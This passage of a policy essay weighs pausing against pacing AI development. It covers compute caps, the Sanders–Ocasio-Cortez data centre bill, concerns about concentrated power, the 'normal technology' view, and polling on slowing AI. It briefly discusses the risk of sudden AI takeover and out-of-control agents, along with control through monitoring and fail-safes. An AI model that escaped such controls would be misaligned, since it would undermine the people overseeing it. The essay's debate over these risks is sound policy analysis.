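The weak point of Leicht's case is that limiting the speed of AI development requires a way to measure it, and Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. (Lambert still prefers "pacing" to "pause".) A complete stop is cruder, but inspectors can recognise one. The two ideas also overlap. A 15% cap on research compute is pacing by Leicht's definition, but the AI Futures Project proposed it because it wants something close to a pause. The main disagreement is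 about what happens when the evidence is unclear. Leicht's version lets development continue unless somebody tightens the limit, and whoever does so would need evidence much faster than METR could provide it in 2026.

### Who would hold the power?

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, objected that such a halt "rations progress through politics". The bill is also a poor example of a safety measure, because companies could still train stronger models in the data centres they already have. It does at least address foreign competition. According to Sanders' summary, quoted in a comment under *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, the bill would ban exports of advanced American chips to countries without comparable protections.

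Bostrom worries that enforcing a pause might require a strong control apparatus, which could push the world toward totalitarianism. He also worries that if the rules exempted national security, AI work could move into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup.

How intrusive a pause would be depends on its design. Intrusiveness is a minor objection to a cap on research compute, which needs auditors at a few very large companies and is no more intrusive than bank supervision. It is a serious objection to MIRI's draft treaty, which would cover small clusters and research itself.

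Power over AI won't be widely shared without a pause either. A handful of companies now decide how fast to develop it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself, and observes that Amodei didn't delay Anthropic's share offering even though he was very concerned about the risks. Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors have an effect only when the government can impose serious penalties.

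Amodei agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but wants a well-defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He sees "many huge problems" with giving the government this power but still prefers it to trusting the companies.

Somebody who fears an overbearing regulator should prefer some kinds of pause to licensing. Officials who approve each model can favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. They have less room to do this if Congress writes a numerical limit into law, because they then only have to check a number. A limit also lets smaller companies catch up while the leaders are held at it, so it could leave the industry less concentrated.

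### What if AI spreads slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI behind most of these arguments. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and trained their workers to suit the new motors.

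Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, leaving decades to adapt. New methods can appear quickly, but turning them into useful products takes longer, and getting organisations to change how they work takes longer still. They expect hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous to be especially slow to adopt AI. They also think people can keep control of AI through ordinary means such as monitoring, access limits and fail-safes, without having to align a superintelligence first.

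On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a pause would not be worth its costs. It is meant to prevent a sudden takeover, which they don't expect, and controls that keep AI in a few hands make the world more fragile because everything then depends on those few. They would rather build resilience, which is useful whether or not the more frightening forecasts come true.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic change, but a weaker reason to dismiss catastrophe, because the most worrying uses of AI don't depend on ordinary organisations changing. AI companies start using their own models immediately. The Hugging Face attack didn't depend on customers, and an attacker with a stolen or open model doesn't have to go through a hospital's approval process. A government can fund resilience during a pause, and the pause would give the defences longer to take effect.

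The "normal technology" view that AI will spread slowly also undermines another argument against pausing, which is that each year of delay will lead to 50 million deaths. If hospitals will take many years to make good use of the models they already have, a year without stronger ones delays new treatments by much less than a year. It is therefore hard for an opponent of a pause to defend both claims.

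### How many people want to slow down?

American polls have found majorities for slowing AI, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In April 2023, YouGov told more than 20,000 adults that over 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% did. The same month, the research group Rethink Priorities asked about 2,400 adults whether they would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research, and offered a neutral answer. In that poll, 51% were in support, 25% were opposed and 20% were neutral.

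In a July 2023 poll of about 1,000 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up. Voters who want slower development may still oppose a pause, so the poll is better evidence of support for slowing AI development than for pausing it.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025, just before it released its Statement on Superintelligence. It reported that a combined 64% thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time.

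None of these questions included a trade-off, such as later medical treatments or a smaller lead over China, so they don't measure how much delay voters would accept. They also predate the Hugging Face attack. Jasmine Sun, a writer who appears with Lambert on *ModelTalk*, thinks public anger about data centres has since merged with fear of out-of-control AI agents. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, recorded in August, Leicht predicted that politicians would study the polling after the midterm elections and enter 2027 convinced they had to do something about AI.
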